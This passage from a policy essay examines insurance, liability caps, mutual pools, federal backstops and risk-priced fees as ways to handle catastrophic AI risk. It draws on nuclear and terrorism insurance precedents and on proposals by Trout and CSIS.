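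American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which runs the private pool, employs engineers who inspect the plants. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, the engineers recommend ways to make accidents less likely and collect information for setting premiums. A poor inspection result can add a surcharge. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that ANI's ratings of plants broadly agree with those of the NRC and of the industry's own inspection body.

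The same article gives an example of insurers judging a rare risk well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government study had put it at one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. This is good evidence that companies with money at stake can correct official optimism, at least when engineers already know a lot about how the equipment fails.

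Insurers have also kept their own stake small. The most ANI will pay has risen little since 1957 after inflation, and is only 3% of the $16.3 billion. The scheme has worked well for the accidents that have happened. The worst, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. The NRC says adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes.

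### What Fukushima cost

The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan was far larger. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had paid ¥11.68 trillion in compensation by March 2026 and expected the total to reach ¥13.76 trillion (about $92 billion at 150 yen to the dollar), according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026), a news report on findings by Japan's Board of Audit. Dismantling the plant and dealing with its contaminated water will cost at least another $39 billion.

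The Congressional Research Service calculates that an American accident like Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation, would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. The industry would therefore pay about half of what TEPCO expects to pay in compensation. Congress would have to provide the other $44 billion or leave victims without it.

Japanese law set no cap on TEPCO's liability, but TEPCO couldn't pay, so the state advanced the money. The state is recovering it from yearly payments by all nuclear operators, extra payments by TEPCO, and the planned sale of TEPCO shares. TEPCO paid nothing extra for fiscal 2022 because it had made a loss. The auditors found that recovery would finish in fiscal 2050 if all the plan's assumptions held, including a share price of ¥1,500. The average price in fiscal 2025 was about ¥615. If the share price and TEPCO's extra payments stay at their 2025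 levels, recovery will take until 2065.

Unlimited liability therefore didn't prevent a state rescue. It did give the state a claim on the company afterwards, though taxpayers still bear much of the interest. The first official cost estimates were also far too low. The Asahi Shimbun's *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2022) reports that in 2016 the government nearly doubled its estimate of the total, from ¥11 trillion to ¥21.5 trillion. An AI backstop with a fixed limit could likewise run out years later, even if lawmakers thought the limit was generous when they set it.

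### Terrorism insurance after September 11

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars, then the most expensive event in the history of insurance. Insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised prices. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

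Businesses still wanted the cover, and lenders often insisted on it. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in November 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and commits the government to paying part of the largest losses. Under the terms in force since 2020:

- The Treasury Secretary must certify the attack as terrorism, and insured losses must exceed $200 million in a year.
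- Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance the act covers.
- Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of the claims and the insurer pays 20%.
- Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles must pay more.

An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $700 million of claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the rest, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million. It charges insurers nothing in advance for this cover. After smaller attacks, it must recover its payments plus 40% through a surcharge on policyholders, but after the largest it can choose not to recover everything.

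Companies can buy terrorism insurance again, but the act is a poor model for AI. An airport has limited power to stop terrorists, so free federal cover weakens its precautions only to a limited extent. An AI developer has much more control over whether its own models cause a disaster. The act also wouldn't cover harm that a model caused by itself. CSIS notes that the act can cover a cyberattack, but only if the Treasury certifies the attack as terrorism.

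### Compulsory cover for a few developers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares two ways of requiring AI insurance. One is a broad law that might make many AI companies carry about $100 million of cover for everyday harms. Insurers would compete to sell it, learn the right price as claims came in, and exclude catastrophes if they could. Trout thinks this would achieve little.

Trout prefers a narrow law that would require only the few most advanced developers to buy cover for named catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more. Insurers couldn't exclude the dangers they usually avoid, such as biological weapons or the failure of power grids. Developers couldn't use a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent. The ban on captives is meant to make an outsider with money at risk examine the developer's models, since a company like Alphabet could easily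 pay a $2 billion claim itself.

That outsider is hard to find. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, but would probably sell none above $500 million. Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers refused, the government would force insurers into a joint pool, which would charge more.

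Nuclear operators own a mutual of this kind, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their own plants. Mutuals tend to be good at preventing losses, because each member pays for the others' carelessness. NEIL's members must also belong to the industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After a bad year, NEIL can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, though the rating agency AM Best says it has never done so.

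An AI mutual would have far fewer members. Suppose five developers each had a 1% yearly chance of a full $2 billion claim. A fair premium would be $20 million each, and NEIL's rule would let the mutual collect another $1 billion in total, half of one claim. Members would have to put in much more money at the start or pay much higher premiums.

Trout's plan would create an institution whose main job was to study AI catastrophes, and would make overconfident developers pay for a risk they would rather ignore. But $2 billion of cover is small next to the possible losses. Take the developer from earlier sections, which has $20 billion and could spend $300 million a year to halve a 1% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. Its $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or 6% to 10% of the limit. If the insurer halved that price in return for the precaution, the developer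 would save $60 million to $100 million, on top of the $100 million that the precaution already saves it in expected damages. The total saving is at most $200 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer still wouldn't take it.

A mutual's lower premiums make it attractive, but they would also weaken this incentive because they leave less room for a discount. Even with $20 billion of cover, premiums would not reflect most of the $100 billion.

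A compulsory pool might also have to accept every developer, even dangerous ones. If it could refuse developers, it would effectively decide who may build frontier models. Lawmakers would need to decide openly whether it should have that power, and give rejected developers a way to appeal.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes liability rules to go with the insurance. As with reactors, the developer alone would be liable, whether or not it was careless, and only up to a cap. Trout argues that a company already can't pay more than it has, so victims would be better off with a higher legal cap backed by compulsory insurance. This is true only up to the amount actually insured. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. A $200 billion cap would be 100 times the $2 billion of cover in the later article, but would pay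 for little more than 1% of a disaster as costly to the United States as Covid was.

Making the developer solely liable would simplify lawsuits and let insurers concentrate their money on a few policies. This rule suits reactors better than AI. A business that buys access to a model decides what to use it for, whereas a company that supplies pumps to a nuclear plant doesn't decide how the plant is run. If the business could never be sued over a catastrophe, it would have less reason to be careful. Trout would accept this drawback because customers have less influence over safety as models act more independently.

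### A federal layer above the industry's money

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop but wait for better evidence before putting it into effect. The first step would be a database of AI incidents at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies could report most incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, but would have to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. The law would stop people from using the reports in lawsuits. Meanwhile, state insurance regulators would identify which AI losses businesses can't insure.

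This is a sensible order, and the database would be useful even if Congress never created a backstop. It would mostly help insurers price common failures, though, since a few years of records can't show how often catastrophes happen. CSIS also argues that AI reports are less sensitive than reports of software flaws, because knowing that a model invented a medical code doesn't help an attacker. That seems right for everyday errors, but not for a report explaining how someone got a model to help design a weapon.

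The backstop would have layers like Price-Anderson's. A July 2026 report by insurers, AI companies and researchers, which CSIS draws on, suggests about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The government would pay above that. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a summary of the July report, says insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but that extreme risks will need special arrangements. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* says the July report also includes a scenario in which an AI failure causes $100 billion of direct losses. The company behind the report sells AI insurance, and critics have pointed out that it gains from such warnings.

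Copying the nuclear scheme too closely could make developers less careful. Suppose five developers had to contribute equally to a $20 billion pool after a disaster, on top of $500 million of private cover, and nobody could sue them for more. The developer that caused the $100 billion catastrophe would owe the pool $4 billion instead of losing its entire $20 billion in court. The precaution would then save it about $22.5 million a year, compared with $100 million under ordinary liability. All five developers together would save only $102.5 million a year.

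Victims would collect $20.5 billion before receiving any federal money, barely more than the developer could have paid alone. The pool would help more if a poorer developer caused the disaster. Nuclear operators have another strong reason to be careful, because an accident can destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars. An AI developer can switch off a faulty model and release a new one, although it may have lost its customers by then.

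Congress could avoid most of this by making the responsible developer pay first, up to the full value of its assets, and by charging riskier developers more for the pool and the federal layer. CSIS also wants private money used before public money. But a free federal guarantee is valuable to developers and their insurers from the day it begins, and they may take more risk because of it. CSIS says the backstop would cost nothing if it never paid a claim, but this counts only the government's cash payments and not the risk it takes on.

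CSIS is right that Congress should define the trigger in advance. After a 2017 cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years disputing whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. An AI law would have to specify which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who decides.

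Developers could also raise money from investors to cover disaster losses, using catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make these bonds a condition of a developer's licence. Investors would put money into a separate company and earn regular payments from the developer. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the money would go towards the losses and the investors would lose it. This fixes one serious weakness of liability, because the money is set aside before a disaster. But the market for catastrophe bonds was only about $50 billion at the end of 2024, and most of them covered storms and earthquakes.

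### A state insurer that charges for risk

Trout (2024) goes further in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposing that the government sell the cover itself. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a computing threshold. Officials would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely those disasters were in a yearly survey.

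The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It works in four steps:

1. Each expert answers a question, such as whether a model trained with a given amount of computing has at least a 1% chance of causing a certain disaster within a year.
2. Each expert also predicts how many of the others will answer yes.
3. The organisers compare the share who gave each answer with the average prediction.
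4. They pay the most to people whose answer was more common than the group predicted.

The method relies on people's tendency to treat their own beliefs as a sign that other informed people may share them. Somebody who believes the risk is high therefore expects more yes answers than a doubter does. Suppose believers expect 50% of experts to say yes, doubters expect 20%, and each group knows what the other expects. A believer then expects half the experts to predict 50% and half to predict 20%, for an average prediction of 35%. A doubter expects a fifth to predict 50% and the rest to predict 20%, for an average of 26%.

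| What the expert really thinks | Expected share saying yes | Expected average prediction of yes | Share ÷ prediction for answering yes | Same ratio for answering no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 35% | 1.43 | 0.77 |
| No | 20% | 26% | 0.77 | 1.08 |

Both do best by answering honestly. (The actual scoring uses logarithms and a slightly different average, and also rewards accurate predictions.) The organisers can pay people without waiting to see whether a disaster happens, so the method is attractive for events that may never happen or that nobody would survive. But it rewards people for reporting what they believe, which can still be wrong even if the whole group is honest.

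Experts earn more by answering honestly only if they expect most of the others to do the same, and developers could lower their fees a lot by lying. If the fee covers the $80 billion that the developer couldn't pay, it is $800 million a year when the annual risk is 1% and $80 million when it is 0.1%. Few governments would pay survey prizes large enough to outweigh a saving of $720 million. Trout therefore suggests excluding a developer's own answers when calculating its fee and ensuring that most respondents are independent. The government would also fine collusion and reward whistleblowers.

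Leaving out a developer's own answers removes one bias but may create another, because each developer could then raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating the risk. Independent experts would have to far outnumber developers, but many of the people who know most about frontier models work, or hope to work, for the companies that build them. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

A fee that tracked each developer's risk would work well in the example. The precaution would cut the developer's fee by $400 million and its expected damages by $100 million, so spending $300 million on it would be worthwhile. This would hold even if the survey estimate were off by a factor of two. At an estimated risk of 0.5%, the fee would fall by $200 million, which together with the $100 million in avoided damages would just cover the cost. At 0.1%, the fee would fall too little, and the developer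 would skip the precaution.

But the fee in Trout's plan depends mainly on how much computing a training run uses, adjusted for more efficient methods. A developer that took the precaution might therefore pay the same fee as one that trained an equally large model without it. Trout makes the same criticism of the old federal fees for reactors, which depended only on a plant's power output. To reward the precaution, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards, and the experts would need to know what they were. A fee based on computing could still discourage very large training runs, and that may be worthwhile in itself.

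Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research. Developers would contribute to projects they found useful, and the government would add more to those with several contributors. Under quadratic financing, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers gave $40 million each, the total would be (5 × √40)², or $1 billion, with the government providing $800 million. That would pay for the $1 billion research programme described earlier, which no developer would fund alone. If one developer gave the whole $200 million, the government would add nothing. Companies would therefore have a reason to split one contribution among several subsidiaries, and the government would have to check who was really paying.

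### Extinction and the limits of compensation

No insurer or industry pool could compensate anyone after human extinction, and Trout accepts that no government could either. A fee collected beforehand would then work only as a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the risk it imposes on others.

A developer can ignore the threat of lawsuits over a catastrophe that would destroy the courts, but it would still have to pay the whole tax up front. The state wouldn't need to hold the money to pay claims, and could spend it on research or inspectors.

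Setting the rate would be very hard. The US Transportation Department has valued preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of about $100 quadrillion, before counting future generations. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would justify a fee of about $100 billion a year, which is more than seven times OpenAI's 2025 revenue and would close the company. A one-in-a-billion chance would justify a fee of about $100 million a year, which OpenAI could easily afford. No survey can reliably distinguish between these two probabilities.

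If officials believe the higher figure, they might as well forbid the training run until the developer can show that it is safer. A ban doesn't require them to decide whether the correct tax is $50 billion or $100 billion. A fee seems better suited to risks that society would accept at some price.

### Would private inspectors weaken public ones?

A strong private insurer could leave lawmakers thinking somebody else was handling the problem, so they might never build a capable public regulator. Trout takes this worry seriously but replies that private oversight often works best when companies fear that the government will step in. Insurers can also test safety measures that the government later requires of everyone.

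Nuclear power partly supports that reply. ANI's inspections supplement those of the NRC and INPO, and the three keep in touch to avoid duplicating work. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO shared them with the company's board and the NRC, which led to the removal of the utility's top executives. Private inspectors had more influence there because a public regulator could act on what they found.

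But the government was already licensing reactors when the insurance pool began, whereas an AI insurer might start work before the United States had a regulator with similar powers. A developer-owned mutual could also outbid a government agency for the few independent experts. It would then know more about the models than the government did, and its owners might prefer to keep its findings private. INPO's disclosure to the NRC was an exception to its usual practice.

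A law requiring insurance could reduce these dangers by giving public inspectors the insurer's reports and making developers help pay for the inspectors. It should also specify that insured developers must still follow safety rules. In both 2024 papers, Trout describes insurance as an addition to regulation, not a full substitute.
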